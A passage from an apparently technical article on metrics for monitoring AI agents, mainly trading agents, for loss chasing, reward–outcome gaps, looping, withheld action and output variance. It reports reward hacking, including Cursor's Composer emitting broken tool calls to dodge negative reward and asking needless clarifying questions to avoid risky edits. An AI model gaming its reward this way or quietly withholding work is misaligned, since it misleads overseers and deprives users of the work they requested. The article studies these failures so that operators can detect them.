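Betting aggressiveness is the average of the shares, 0.456. The bet rose after two of the three losses that preceded another bet, so loss chasing is 0.667. Two of the four bets were extreme, so extreme betting is 0.5. The index is 0.4 × 0.456 + 0.3 × 0.667 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.532.

In the last round, after three losses in a row, the model bets all the money it has left, but this doesn't count as loss chasing because the $35 bet is no larger than the previous one. The share-based measure does count it, since the share of its balance that the model bets doubles from 0.5 to 1. But that share would also rise for a model that bet $10 every round as its balance fell, so Lee and colleagues needed the fixed-bet games for comparison.

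Another weakness of the index is that its weights are chosen by hand, and changing them can reverse which of two sessions looks worse. Suppose one model bets $50 once, loses and stops, scoring 0.50. Another bets $5, $6, $7, $8, $9 and $10, loses every bet, and scores 0.34. With weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the scores become 0.30 and 0.62. The expected losses in the two sessions were almost the same, $5.00 and $4.50.

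No part of the index measures persistence. A model that repeatedly bets $5 from a balance of $100 scores about 0.02 at first, although it can play for hours, losing an average of 10 per cent of everything it stakes. The loss-chasing part also cannot detect a model that risks everything at once. Of the 769 games in which Gemini-2.5-Flash went bankrupt with variable bets, 320 ended on a large first bet, with no earlier loss to chase.

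Lee and colleagues' main evidence for the index was that it correlated with bankruptcy across the 32 prompts, with coefficients from 0.770 to 0.933 in the four models. Some of this correlation is built into the index, because a balance can only reach zero if the last bet stakes all of it, and such a bet adds the maximum to betting aggressiveness and counts as extreme. A fairer test would compute the index from the first few rounds and see whether it predicts later bankruptcy. The later version of the paper drops the weighted index and reports the components separately. This is also better for monitoring, because an operator who sees only a total of 0.53 doesn't know what to fix.

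### When a large bet is a mistake

An "extreme" bet of half the balance is only a mistake relative to the odds. The Kelly fraction, a standard result in the theory of betting, gives the share of the balance that makes it grow fastest over many repeated bets. If a bet wins with probability p and pays a net profit of b dollars per dollar staked (this b is the odds, not the bet), staking a share f gives an average growth in the logarithm of the balance of

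g(f) = p ln(1 + bf) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

Setting the derivative to zero gives f = p − (1 − p)/b. On a win, the slot machine returns three dollars for each dollar bet, a net profit of two, so b = 2 and f = 0.3 − 0.7/2 = −0.05. A negative fraction would mean taking the casino's side of the bet, which the player can't do, so the right stake is zero.

With a 40 per cent chance of winning, the Kelly fraction would be 0.4 − 0.6/2 = 0.10, so the $10 opening bet in the worked session would be exactly right. The later bet of $35 from $70 would be five times the Kelly amount. Bets would return an average profit of 20 per cent of the stake, but staking half the balance each round would shrink the balance by about 13 per cent per round in the long run. If the chance of winning were above two-thirds, the Kelly fraction would exceed one half, and the growth-maximising bet would count as extreme on the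 index.

A common approximation for the right size of a trading position is f ≈ μ/σ², where μ is the expected return above the cost of borrowing and σ² is the variance of the return. If volatility σ doubles and the expected return stays the same, the right position falls to a quarter of its size. Barton and colleagues' agents kept a median leverage of five in both calm and volatile markets. If five was the right leverage in the calm market, they should have cut it to 1.25 when volatility doubled.

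Nobody knows μ exactly, and small errors in it change f a great deal, so many traders stake less than f. A monitor can still use f as an upper limit on the agent's stake, as long as the estimate of μ doesn't come from the agent. Otherwise, the agent could justify any position by raising its estimate after a loss.

A fair judgement also depends on what the agent knew. Only some of the slot-machine prompts stated the odds. Across four models, prompts that stated both the payout and the chance of winning had bankruptcy rates about 5 to 8 percentage points lower than other prompts with the same number of added passages. The models often went bankrupt even when they had enough information to work out the average loss. Lee and colleagues then told five models that the game had a negative expected value and that stopping at once was best. Under variable betting with a $70 limit, bankruptcy fell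 from 32 to 2 per cent for Gemini-2.5-Flash and from 82 to 47 per cent for LLaMA-3.1-8B.

The agent's objective can also make loss chasing an effective strategy. Suppose an agent has $100 and its only objective is to reach $120. Each bet has a 30 per cent chance of winning and returns a profit of twice the stake. The agent bets $10, because a win would take it to $120. After a loss it has $90 and needs $30 more, so it bets $15, and after further losses it bets $22.50 and then $33.75. The chance that one of these four bets wins is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76 per cent. If the agent stops after the fourth loss, its expected final balance is about $95.70, so it usually reaches its target but loses money on average. This behaviour still fits the definition of compulsive, but the remedy is to change the target. A firm that sets its trading agent a monthly profit goal can expect similar loss chasing towards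 the end of a bad month.

### Signals inside the model

Lee and colleagues also looked for signs of risk-taking inside LLaMA-3.1-8B. In the first version, they ran 6,400 games, of which 211 ended in bankruptcy and 6,189 in a voluntary stop. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many features, most of them inactive at any moment. Across seven layers, 3,365 features differed clearly between the two outcomes.

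To test whether these features affected the decision, they replaced the features' values with the average from the safe or the bankrupt games and let the model continue. They found that 441 features did, 361 of them "safe" and 80 "risky". Inserting the safe values raised the stopping rate by 29.6 per cent in safe situations and 28.4 per cent in risky ones. In risky situations, inserting the safe values also cut bankruptcy by 14.2 per cent, while inserting the risky values raised it by 11.7 per cent. They concluded that specific features directly control risk-taking.

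The later version makes a narrower claim. A signal built from sparse features could indicate the level of risk, but adding it to the model's activity or removing it barely changed the bet. An internal signal can therefore be useful as a warning without being a way to control the agent. Removing a different signal, built by comparing the model's internal activity before large and small bets, lowered Gemma-2-9B's average bet from 6.6 to 2.8 per cent of the balance.

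A model's internal features add modestly to the warning an ordinary log gives. On Gemma-2-9B's slot-machine games, the game log alone explained 14 per cent of the variation in the risk measure, and the log and internal features together explained about 20 per cent. The rule for detecting loss chasing from sparse features in the slot machine did worse than a random baseline on another gambling task. To use internal features, a firm would need access to the model's weights and a new rule for each task, so for most trading agents the log of orders and balances is the place to start.

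### Whether "addiction" fits, and whether newer models behave this way

The paper's experiments show models continuing to bet and raising their stakes, and internal features that differ between outcomes. Any system whose decisions depend on its internal state will have such features. The experiments don't establish the first version's conclusion that AI systems have developed human-like addiction mechanisms and don't merely imitate surface behaviour. Gambling disorder in people also involves failed attempts to stop and harm to the rest of a person's life, and the game has no equivalent of either. For Gemini-2.5-Flash, adding one instruction prevented nearly all bankruptcies.

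Imitation of people is another plausible explanation for loss chasing. People tend to judge results against a reference point, such as the amount they started with, and to take more risk when they are below it. *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises this as part of prospect theory and lists earlier studies in which language models reproduced human biases. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) showed that the bias can depend on the prompt. Its prompts described how a sample of people had chosen between lotteries. Qwen agents weighted losses about 1.74 times as heavily as gains when the sample was loss-averse, and about 0.94 times as heavily when it was gain-seeking. The size of the sample made almost no difference. A trading agent may pick up risk habits from records of past trades in the same way, so an operator investigating loss chasing should check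 what the agent had just read.

Nobody appears to have repeated the slot-machine study on a model released in 2026. All six of its models are old, and most are small. Related papers published in 2026 also tested older models. *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* used GPT-4.1. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* compared four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, on choices between a certain loss and a gamble that would lead to either no loss or a larger one. GPT-4.1 gambled more often than GPT-4o, which gambled more often than GPT-4. This doesn't support the hope that the behaviour fades as models improve, but even GPT-4.1 is much older than the current generation of models.

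The evidence closest to trading is mixed. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) ran agents in a simulated stock market and compared 16 strongly loss-averse agents with 16 weakly loss-averse ones. The strongly loss-averse agents were more likely to keep their trading style after recent losses, though the effect was weaker for DeepSeek than for GPT-4o-mini, Gemini and Qwen. Monitoring bet sizes alone would miss this kind of persistence. But the deployed agents that Naja and colleagues and Barton and colleagues studied showed no clear loss chasing. An operator therefore has to measure whether a current trading agent chases losses, rather than assume either way.

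### Goals that have a sufficient level

Some quantities are only worth increasing up to a point. For example, a firm may want its agent to hold $20,000 in cash for expected withdrawals and invest the rest. Pihlakas and colleagues (2025) tested language models on tasks of this kind and found that they sometimes kept maximising a quantity that was already sufficient.

The investment game provides related evidence because models can raise the targets they set themselves. By a strict count of stated goals, the four closed models did so in 36.8 per cent of games when the prompt asked for a target and in 0.1 per cent under the basic prompt. Raising a target early might reflect a better plan, so Lee and colleagues also did a separate count of revisions made after the balance had reached the existing target. All four models still made more of these revisions when the prompt asked for a target. In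 one game, GPT-4o-mini doubled its opening $100 and then aimed for at least $500, citing the need for a "substantial buffer".

A monitor can detect compulsive behaviour if it records the sufficient level T of a quantity x separately from the agent's own statements. It can then measure the excess, max(0, x − T), and count the agent's actions that raise x further after x has passed T. The monitor can't detect the problem from the reward alone if the reward keeps rising with x. Changing the reward to min(x, T) removes the incentive to raise x beyond T, but an agent may still do so out of habit or because of its prompt, so the measurement remains useful.

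### Metrics for a trading agent

In trading, the equivalent of a bet is the amount an order puts at risk. For a position with a stop-loss, this is roughly the position size multiplied by the percentage distance from the current price to the stop. A $5,000 position with a stop 4 per cent away risks about $200, or 2 per cent of a $10,000 account. Without a stop, the monitor can use a large but plausible daily price move. The position's face value is a poor substitute, because the same $5,000 can carry very different risks in a government bond and a small cryptocurrency.

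| Metric | Calculation | Innocent reasons for a high value |
|---|---|---|
| Size response | Average ln(next risk ÷ previous risk), computed separately after losses and gains | A plan to buy in stages, declared beforehand; a change in volatility |
| Share of capital at risk | Risk of all open positions ÷ account value | A high risk setting chosen by the user |
| Continuation | Share of stop conditions after which the agent attempts an order that adds risk | An approved exception |
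| Time to re-entry | Time from closing a losing position to the next order that adds risk | A strategy that trades constantly |
| Cost of turnover | Value traded × cost per dollar traded, as a share of the account | A strategy whose expected profit exceeds its costs |

Because the size response uses a logarithm, a doubling and a halving cancel out. If an agent typically raises its risk by 50 per cent after a loss and leaves it unchanged after a gain, its average response is 0.41 after losses and 0 after gains. Both averages are worth keeping, because an agent that averages 0.41 in both cases is escalating regardless of the outcome, yet the difference between its averages is zero.

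The monitor also has to decide what counts as a loss. If it counts only closed positions, an agent that keeps its losing positions open will appear to have no losses to chase, even while it adds to those positions. It is safer to value the whole account at each decision and count a loss whenever the value has fallen since the previous decision, after adjusting for deposits and withdrawals. Adding to an open losing position then counts as raising the stake after a loss.

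The LLaMA-3.1-8B experiment most strongly supports continuation as a metric, but measuring it requires a stop condition that someone other than the agent has set in advance. This could be a daily loss limit, a profit target, or a description of market conditions in which the strategy no longer applies. The count should include orders rejected by a hard limit (a bound enforced outside the agent) and exclude orders that close or reduce a position. Suppose an agent reaches its daily loss limit on 12 days and then tries to take on new risk on 9 of them. Its continuation rate is 75 per cent, even if the limit blocked every order and the account shows nothing unusual.

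The time to re-entry should also account for sessions that end without another order. If an agent re-enters after 2 minutes in three sessions and stays out until the close in seven, an average over only the three would suggest that it usually re-enters quickly. For the other seven, the analyst should record the time to re-entry as at least the time from exit to the close, just as medical researchers record survival times for patients who are still alive when a study ends. If an agent runs on a schedule, the monitor should count the chances to re-enter that the agent passed up instead of the minutes, because an agent that runs every fifteen minutes can't re-enter sooner.

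An agent's expected trading losses grow with its turnover, just as a gambler's grow with the total staked at a slot machine. An agent with a $10,000 account that trades $200,000 in a day at a cost of 0.05 per cent pays $100, or 1 per cent of the account. If it cannot predict prices, this is its expected loss for the day, even if each order is small.

The agent's own text can add context but is weak evidence by itself. Lee and colleagues searched the models' explanations for phrases such as "recover" and "win back", and found more of them under variable betting in five of the six models. But the search also matched a warning in GPT-4.1-mini's output that raising bets to recover losses faster could use up the remaining money. Lee and colleagues note that nobody has validated the keyword rules against human judgement.

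Online gambling companies already look for similar patterns in people. They commonly check for rising stakes, repeated deposits within a session, cancelled withdrawals, longer sessions and a quick return after heavy losses. The products may matter too. Farrell, Bennett and Myles (2026), in *More frequent use of live sports-betting features is associated with increased risk*, compared people with and without gambling harm and linked harm to frequent use of features for betting during a match. This kind of comparison can't show whether the features cause harm or attract people who already gamble too much. Some of the companies' warning signs have close equivalents in trading. A cancelled withdrawal resembles an agent moving reserved cash back into its trading balance, and a repeated deposit resembles an agent asking for a higher limit after a loss. Neither appears in a record of completed trades,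 so the monitor has to collect transfers and requests as well.

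## Measuring degenerate behaviour

Degenerate behaviour can leave stakes and balances looking normal. An agent may exploit a flaw in the score, make the same call repeatedly, or avoid any action that could count against it. An operator needs a different measurement for each.

### The gap between reward and outcome

When an agent games its reward, the reward rises while the independent outcome stays flat or gets worse. The two usually come in different units, so the operator has to put them on a common scale before comparing them. Let R be the reward over some period, such as a week, and Y the independent outcome over the same period. With the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each taken from the baseline, the gap is

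G = (R − μ_R)/σ_R − (Y − μ_Y)/σ_Y

Suppose an operator scores a trading agent on realised profit and uses the change in account value as the independent outcome. In the baseline weeks, realised profit averaged $500 with a standard deviation of $200, and account value rose by an average of $400 with a standard deviation of $400. This week the agent realises $900, but the account loses $200. The reward is 2 standard deviations above its mean and the outcome is 1.5 below, so the gap is 3.5 standard deviations.

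In another week the agent realises its usual $500 while the account loses $1,000. The gap is again 3.5, but the likely cause is different. Selling winners and keeping losers would explain the earlier week's $900 of realised profit, whereas this week's $1,000 loss looks more like a market fall that hit the agent's open positions. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026), a framework for comparing forms of reward hacking, advises reporting both scores separately rather than relying on the gap alone.

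Whether a gap is unusually large depends on r, the correlation between reward and outcome in the baseline period. The standard deviation of G in that period is √(2(1 − r)). If r is 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.63, and a gap of 3.5 is more than five times as large. If r is 0.3, the standard deviation is 1.18, and the same gap is about three times as large. If r is close to zero, the reward did not predict the outcome even in the baseline period, and the operator would do better to monitor the outcome directly.

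The same correlation is central to how Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies*. They call a reward a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true objective under some base policy, such as ordinary human behaviour. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy makes the true result worse than under the base policy. In their traffic simulation, for example, higher average speed correlates with shorter commutes as long as cars drive as people do. When they trained a policy to maximise speed, the correlation broke down and commutes became worse than under the base policy. They found the same pattern in simulations of pandemic control and blood-glucose control, and in training a language model on human preferences.

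If the agent was already gaming its reward during the baseline period, standardising against its own record sets the average gap to zero and hides the problem. It is therefore better to take the baseline from an earlier agent or from human traders where possible.

A monitor should also flag cases that fall short of Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. Wahi describes a production system in which a prompt change raised a judge model's approval rate for explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The new prompt had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. The case falls short of the definition because the true result was no worse than before, but the reward no longer tracked it, and the prompt would have carried the same vocabulary into every later session.

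### Choosing the outcome and reading the gap

A usable outcome measure has to stay out of the agent's reward, instructions and memory, and someone other than the agent has to record it. It should also be hard to improve except by doing the job. In *The road to better completions*, GitHub reports the number of accepted and retained characters alongside the acceptance rate for its code suggestions. A programmer can accept a suggestion with one keystroke and delete it a minute later, so retained text is harder to inflate than the acceptance rate. However, retention can only be measured after some time has passed.

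Staff can also optimise an outcome without showing it to the agent. If they try twenty prompts and keep the one that produces the highest account value, they favour prompts that happen to exploit weaknesses in that measure. An operator that tunes its agent this way also needs an outcome it doesn't use to choose prompts, such as expert grades for a random sample of sessions.

Subtracting the return of a comparable passive portfolio from the change in a trading agent's account value removes much of the market's influence. In the week with the $1,000 loss, the gap would shrink if the passive portfolio had fallen by a similar amount.

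Gaming can widen the gap between reward and outcome relative to the baseline, but so can harder tasks, late records or a fault in the outcome measure. To tell gaming from honest failure in a single session, the operator has to read the trace. An agent can also game some sessions while the average gap stays almost steady. If it games 2 per cent of its sessions, and each of those has a gap of 3, those sessions add only 0.06 to the average. The operator should therefore examine the sessions with the largest gaps as well as the average.

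### Cursor's live training

Cursor's coding model, Composer, gamed its reward in two ways while people were using it, and one of them was visible as a drop in useful activity. According to Jackson and colleagues, in each five-hour training cycle Cursor collects billions of tokens (small pieces of text) from users' interactions with the current version, adjusts the model's weights, and runs tests to catch serious regressions before release.

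Composer emitted broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid negative reward because Cursor discarded any example with an invalid call. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as negative. The natural metric for this fault would be the share of tool calls that are invalid, although Jackson and colleagues do not say how they found the fault.

Composer then learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Suppose, for illustration, that an edit earns +1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user rejects it, while a question earns 0. An edit with a 40 per cent chance of being kept earns 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, so asking is better. An unnecessary question earns 0 however many came before it, so training keeps favouring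 questions. If each unnecessary question earned −0.4 instead, the same edit would be the better choice.

This showed up in the share of responses in which Composer edited code. Jackson and colleagues say that the share would have fallen sharply without intervention, but that they caught the decline through monitoring and stabilised the rate by changing the reward function. They don't publish the new reward function or the threshold at which they acted.

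The company's account gives A/B results for Composer 1.5. The measure of whether the agent's edits persist in the codebase rose by 2.28 per cent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and latency fell by 10.3 per cent. These figures are for live training as a whole, and the account doesn't connect them to either repair. It also gives no sample sizes or margins of error. Everything known about the case comes from the company, which has an interest in presenting its training method as a success.

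None of the three A/B measures would necessarily have revealed the withheld edits. If Cursor computes persistence per edit, skipping risky edits would raise the persistence rate. A question is also usually quicker to produce than an edit, and a user who has received no bad code has less reason to complain.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with among real users than in a simulated test, and that each attempt amounts to a bug report. They say this holds only if the reward captures what users want. The sycophantic GPT-4o update is a counterexample, since users' approval was part of the problem.

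### Action entropy

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) mentions a simpler kind of collapse, in which the model came to use only one of its tools, the terminal. Cursor noticed this while monitoring training, and says it occasionally adds rewards to correct such habits.

Action entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads its actions. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of each action in a window of the trace, the entropy in bits is

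H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

An agent that uses four actions equally often has an entropy of 4 × 0.25 × 2 = 2 bits. If it uses one action 97 per cent of the time and the others 1 per cent each, the first contributes 0.97 × 0.044 ≈ 0.04 bits and the other three contribute 3 × 0.01 × 6.64 ≈ 0.20 bits, for a total of 0.24 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of actions, which falls from 4 to about 1.2.

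Low entropy in an agent's actions is often appropriate. A trading agent that checks the market every minute and chooses between holding, buying, selling and cancelling should probably hold nearly every time. At 2 bits, the maximum for four actions, it would trade or cancel in three minutes out of four, and its costs would soon exceed any plausible profit. The operator should therefore compare entropy with a baseline for the same task under similar conditions, and investigate both rises and falls.

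An agent's behaviour can become more varied while its work gets worse. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on joint tests by government AI institutes, including a set of hacking challenges. One model was tested at different temperatures, and a higher temperature makes a model's choices more random. Raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 increased the number of distinct tool messages by about 142 per cent but lowered the model's average score by about 39 per cent.

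Entropy also ignores order. An agent that repeats search, open, close and back in the same order for an hour has an entropy of 2 bits, the maximum for four actions. The analyst can catch this by computing the entropy of the next action given the previous one, which is zero for a fixed cycle. The result also depends on whether the analyst counts a tool's arguments as part of the action. An agent that reads twenty different files with one tool has zero entropy by tool name, but 4.3 bits if each combination of tool and file is a separate action.

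### Repeated calls

The repeated-call rate, which is the fraction of calls that are repeats, detects loops more directly. A call counts as a repeat if the agent called the same tool with the same arguments within the last k steps and the relevant state has not changed since.

The monitor often can't observe the state directly, but it can compare the results of calls. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a loop as a repeated call that returns the same observation and so adds no information. In one of its examples, an agent counting clusters of servers searches three times for an unvisited server without marking the one it finds as visited. Each search returns the same coordinates, so the last two count as loops. A repeated call that returns something new does not count, so an agent can request a changing price every minute without triggering the metric.

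This rule has two weaknesses in trading. An agent checking whether an order has filled may receive "pending" ten times in a row, and the rule flags it although it is only waiting. More seriously, the rule can miss duplicate orders. An agent that submits the same order twice usually gets a new order number each time. Because the results differ and the account has changed, neither version of the rule counts the duplicate, although it may be the most expensive repeat in the trace. The monitor needs a separate count of identical orders submitted within a short period.

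A detector for repeated tool calls can be simple. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes one that converts each call's tool name and arguments into a short fingerprint and keeps the last 20. If a fingerprint appears three times, the system skips the call and inserts a warning into the conversation. If it appears again after the warning, the system pauses and asks the user whether to continue. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a set of tests for agents' errors, also uses the third repetition, on the grounds that it already exceeds ordinary human trial and error. The coding-agent detector doesn't compare the calls' results, so an operator whose agents poll for updates would need to exempt those calls.

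### How often agents loop, and what it costs

Recent studies find repetition in from 2 per cent to nearly two-thirds of tasks, partly because they count different things. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) counted tasks with at least one repeated call, and compared agents that choose one call at a time with agents that plan all their calls in advance. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) counted an action as repeated only from the third time the agent took it in the same state.

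| Study | Agent and task | What counts as repetition | Share of tasks or runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, multi-step tool tasks | One repeated call with the same result | 29.0% with full history; 57.3% with summarised history |
| *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* | Gemini-3-Flash, question answering | One repeated call with the same arguments | 30–45% step by step; 1.9% and 5.9% with a full plan |
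| Seah and colleagues | Two unnamed models, hacking challenges | The same call in at least three consecutive turns | 12.4% and 28.9% |
| *Stop Going in Circles* | Jev-1.13.0, household, map and cooking tasks | The same action in the same state, third time or later | 33%, 64% and 51% |

Seah and colleagues' measure probably includes some false positives. In their published example, an agent typed "HEAD NORTH" three times, which might be a loop or three steps north. Jev's result shows that one-step tests can miss looping, because the same model chose the correct tool in all 200 single-choice cases, then looped in a third or more of the longer tasks.

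Loops waste money even if the task eventually succeeds. Among Chen and colleagues' Qwen3-8B runs with summarised history, looping runs took an average of 10.5 more actions and produced about 11,000 more transcript tokens than loop-free ones. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects and identified 68 loops without an effective limit, of which 95.6 per cent could keep incurring model charges until the budget ran out. The fault in these projects lies in the program around the model, such as code that keeps requesting a new plan until it receives one it can parse.

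Looping runs also fail more often. Across six models, Chen and colleagues found that 59.5 per cent of looping runs failed, compared with 33.4 per cent of the others. For Gemini 3.1 Pro the figures were 48 and 12 per cent. This doesn't establish that loops cause failure, because a hard task could cause both. *SWE-smith* (2025), a paper on training coding agents, reports that suppressing repetition with warnings and resampling did not improve success rates much, and suggests that repetition may be a symptom of difficulty.

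To reduce loops, Chen and colleagues trained models to prefer the action that had eventually broken each loop over the action that had continued it. For Qwen3-8B, the share of tasks with loops fell from 57.3 to 6.1 per cent and the average number of steps from 15.0 to 4.7, but success rose only from 25.1 to 25.9 per cent. For Qwen3-32B, success rose more, from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent. An operator can reasonably treat a loop as a sign of waste and a reason to look closer, but not as proof of failure, since 24 of the 159 tasks with repeated steps in *Stop Going in Circles* still succeeded.

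A jump in the repeated-call rate may come from the agent's memory settings. Chen and colleagues took 300 histories, each ending just before the agent's next action, and compared each with a copy that lacked the record of the agent's latest completed call. The agent repeated that call in 48.8 per cent of samples without the record and 3.3 per cent with it. An operator that shortens the stored history to save money should expect more loops, even though the model and its reward stay the same.

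Simple interventions can help, but they can also hide the behaviour from a monitor that records only completed calls. In *RADAgent* (2026), an agent for analysing DNA-sequencing data, an automatic nudge ended 12 of 14 loops. Chen and colleagues tried a blocker that refuses repeated calls and returns the earlier result. Qwen3-8B still proposed a repeated call in 71.3 per cent of tasks, about the same as the 69.8 per cent without the blocker. As with trading orders, the monitor should therefore count attempts.

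### Withheld action

Composer's clarifying questions are one example of an agent protecting its reward by doing less. An agent may refuse a task, defer it by asking a question or handing it back, or stop early with time or budget to spare. The operator can measure each behaviour as a share of the agent's opportunities to act. A share of completed actions would be misleading because it excludes the actions the agent withheld.

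Suppose an operator rewards a trading agent for its percentage of winning trades, and the strategy's rules identify 200 opportunities a month. At first the agent takes 120 of them and wins 66, or 55 per cent. Later it takes 20 and wins 16, or 80 per cent. The reward has improved, but winning trades as a share of opportunities have fallen from 33 to 8 per cent. The operator has to compile the list of opportunities by applying the rules to market data, since the agent could otherwise shorten it.

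The trading agent's wins per opportunity fell sharply as it did less, but doing less can also be an improvement. In September 2025, Cursor announced a new version of Tab, its autocomplete model. Jain's *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* reports that it makes 21 per cent fewer suggestions and has a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. If both are relative changes and users gave it as many opportunities as before, the number of accepted suggestions rose slightly (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so users received about the same amount of useful text with fewer interruptions.

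Whether an agent should refuse or ask a question depends on the request. Seah and colleagues, in their tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, passed an agent that refused a malicious task but failed one that refused a harmless task. If a harmless task lacked necessary details, asking for them counted as a pass. An operator should compute the rates of refusals and questions separately for each kind of request, because a rise in the overall refusal rate might only mean that more users are asking for forbidden things.

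Cursor tests Composer 2 on ambiguous prompts and on questions where it should leave the code alone. Together, these tests guard against a model that always edits or never edits. In live use, the operator can also track the share of clarifying questions that users answer by simply confirming their original request. If this share rises, the agent is probably asking about things it already knows.

Early stops also need careful interpretation, because stopping may be the right response to a broken tool. In the hacking challenges, one of Seah and colleagues' models tended to give up, often after a spell of repetition, while the other more often kept restating the same plan. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment, such as timeouts and missing files, in 40 per cent of the failed attempts by the model that tended to give up. The monitor should therefore record tool errors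 next to early stops.

### Cost per successful task

Dividing the total tokens used by the number of successful tasks combines waste and failure in one figure. Chen and colleagues' results show why the average number of tokens per task isn't enough. When Qwen3-8B worked from a summarised history instead of its full history, its average use fell slightly, from about 24,300 to 23,900 tokens per task, but its success rate also fell, from 31.7 to 25.1 per cent. Tokens per success therefore rose by roughly a quarter, from about 77,000 to 95,000.

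The operator can also calculate how many tool calls, minutes, trading fees or questions to the user an agent uses per success. This requires an independent measure of success, since an agent that games its score would otherwise appear efficient. The operator also has to report the number of successes per opportunity, because an agent can use less per success by taking only the easiest tasks.

### Distance from a reference policy

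The metrics above look for particular patterns. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far an agent's choices have moved from those of a reference policy, whatever form the change takes. The reference might be the last approved version or the agent's behaviour during the baseline period. If q(a) is the current share of action a and p(a) is its share under the reference, then

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(a) log₂ (q(a)/p(a))

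The KL divergence of an agent's action distribution from a reference distribution is zero when the two match and grows as the agent favours actions that were rare under the reference. Suppose a trading agent used to hold 97 per cent of the time and buy, sell and cancel 1 per cent each. Now it buys 97 per cent of the time and does each of the others 1 per cent. The entropy of its actions is still 0.24 bits, but the KL divergence is 0.97 log₂ 97 + 0.01 log₂ (1/97), or about 6.3 bits.

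If the agent takes an action that never occurred under the reference, p(a) is zero and the divergence is infinite. A monitor that works from logs can avoid this by adding a small count to every action in both periods. An operator with access to the model's probabilities can instead sample actions from the current policy, compute r = p/q for each, and average −log r. Many training programs use the average of (r − 1) − log r, which is more precise when the policies are close. Cursor avoids this second estimator in training because its variance grows sharply as the policies move apart, which is also when a monitor is most needed.

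Comparing how often an agent takes each action can miss a change in the circumstances in which it acts. A trading agent might hold 97 per cent of the time in two periods, but with 5 per cent of the account invested in the first and 80 per cent in the second. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare how often each policy reaches each combination of state and action. In their training experiments, penalising differences in these frequencies prevented reward hacking better than penalising differences in actions alone. They did not test monitoring, but an operator can apply the idea by counting pairs such as "hold with more than half the account invested".

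Distance does not measure harm. Wahi points out that an agent can move a long way in a direction where its reward remains accurate, while a small move can be enough to exploit a flaw. For example, an operator might generate 16 answers and keep the one with the highest reward. Wahi cites a bound showing that this shifts the policy by at most ln 16 − 15/16 nats, or about 2.6 bits. But if 5 per cent of the model's answers exploit a flaw that earns the top score, 56 per cent of such batches will contain at least one of them, and the operator will select one.

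| Metric | What it reveals | Legitimate change that looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| Reward–outcome gap | Reward rising without a matching outcome | A market fall that hits open positions; late outcome records |
| Action entropy | Collapse onto a few actions, or erratic switching | A quiet market in which holding is right; a new task |
| Repeated-call rate | Loops that add no information | Waiting for an order to fill; retrying after an outage |
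| Identical orders in a short period | Duplicate trades | A planned purchase in equal parts |
| Refusal, deferral and early-stop rates | Avoidance of actions that could lower the reward | Vaguer or riskier requests; stricter rules; broken tools |
| Successes per opportunity | Selective work on easy cases | Harder tasks or poorer market conditions |
| Cost per successful task | Wasted steps and failed work | Harder tasks; higher model prices or trading fees |
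| KL divergence from a reference policy | Any shift in the mix of actions | A new tool, model version or approved strategy |

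## Measuring high variance and telling it from bad luck

Suppose a trading agent gains 12 per cent in one month and loses 12 per cent in the next. It may have behaved erratically, or followed one sensible rule through two different markets. The account balance doesn't show which, because it depends on both the agent's choices and market conditions.

### Four sources of spread

| Source | Example in trading | How to isolate it |
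|---|---|---|
| Environment | Prices rise one week and fall the next | Run the same agent many times through each of several price histories, then compare the averages |
| Sampling in the model | Given the same input, the model orders 2 per cent of the account once and 10 per cent another time | Replay identical inputs |
| Differences between runs | One copy of the agent writes in its memory that an asset is unreliable, and avoids it for months | Run several copies through the same simulated market |
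| Change over time | The provider updates the model | Replay the same saved inputs every week |

Sampling makes an agent's behaviour vary between runs because the language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text and then draws one at random. A small difference in one draw can last if the agent stores the result in its memory, and two initially identical copies then behave differently for the rest of their runs.

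*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) proposed much of the standard method for measuring variance in reinforcement learning. It measures variation over time within one training run, between training runs, and between repeated attempts by a fixed policy. To separate the causes, the paper suggests holding some of them constant, for example by using the same random seed, the number that determines a simulation's chance events. Most operators of language-model agents can't retrain the model, so their nearest equivalent of a new training run is a fresh copy of the agent with its own memory.

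### Replaying identical inputs

To measure the model's share of the spread, the operator takes the exact input the agent had at a past decision, sends it to the model many times without carrying out the orders, and records the size of each proposed order. The market is the same in every replay, so any differences come from the model. If A is the order size and x is the input, the total variance splits into two parts:

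Var(A) = E[Var(A | x)] + Var(E[A | x])

The first part is the average variance among replays of the same input, which is the variance due to the model. The second is the variance of the average order across different inputs, which reflects how the agent responds to its circumstances.

| Saved input | Order size in four replays (% of account) | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm market | 4, 5, 5, 6 | 5 | 0.5 |
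| Rising market | 9, 10, 10, 11 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Failed news search | 0, 10, 20, 30 | 15 | 125 |

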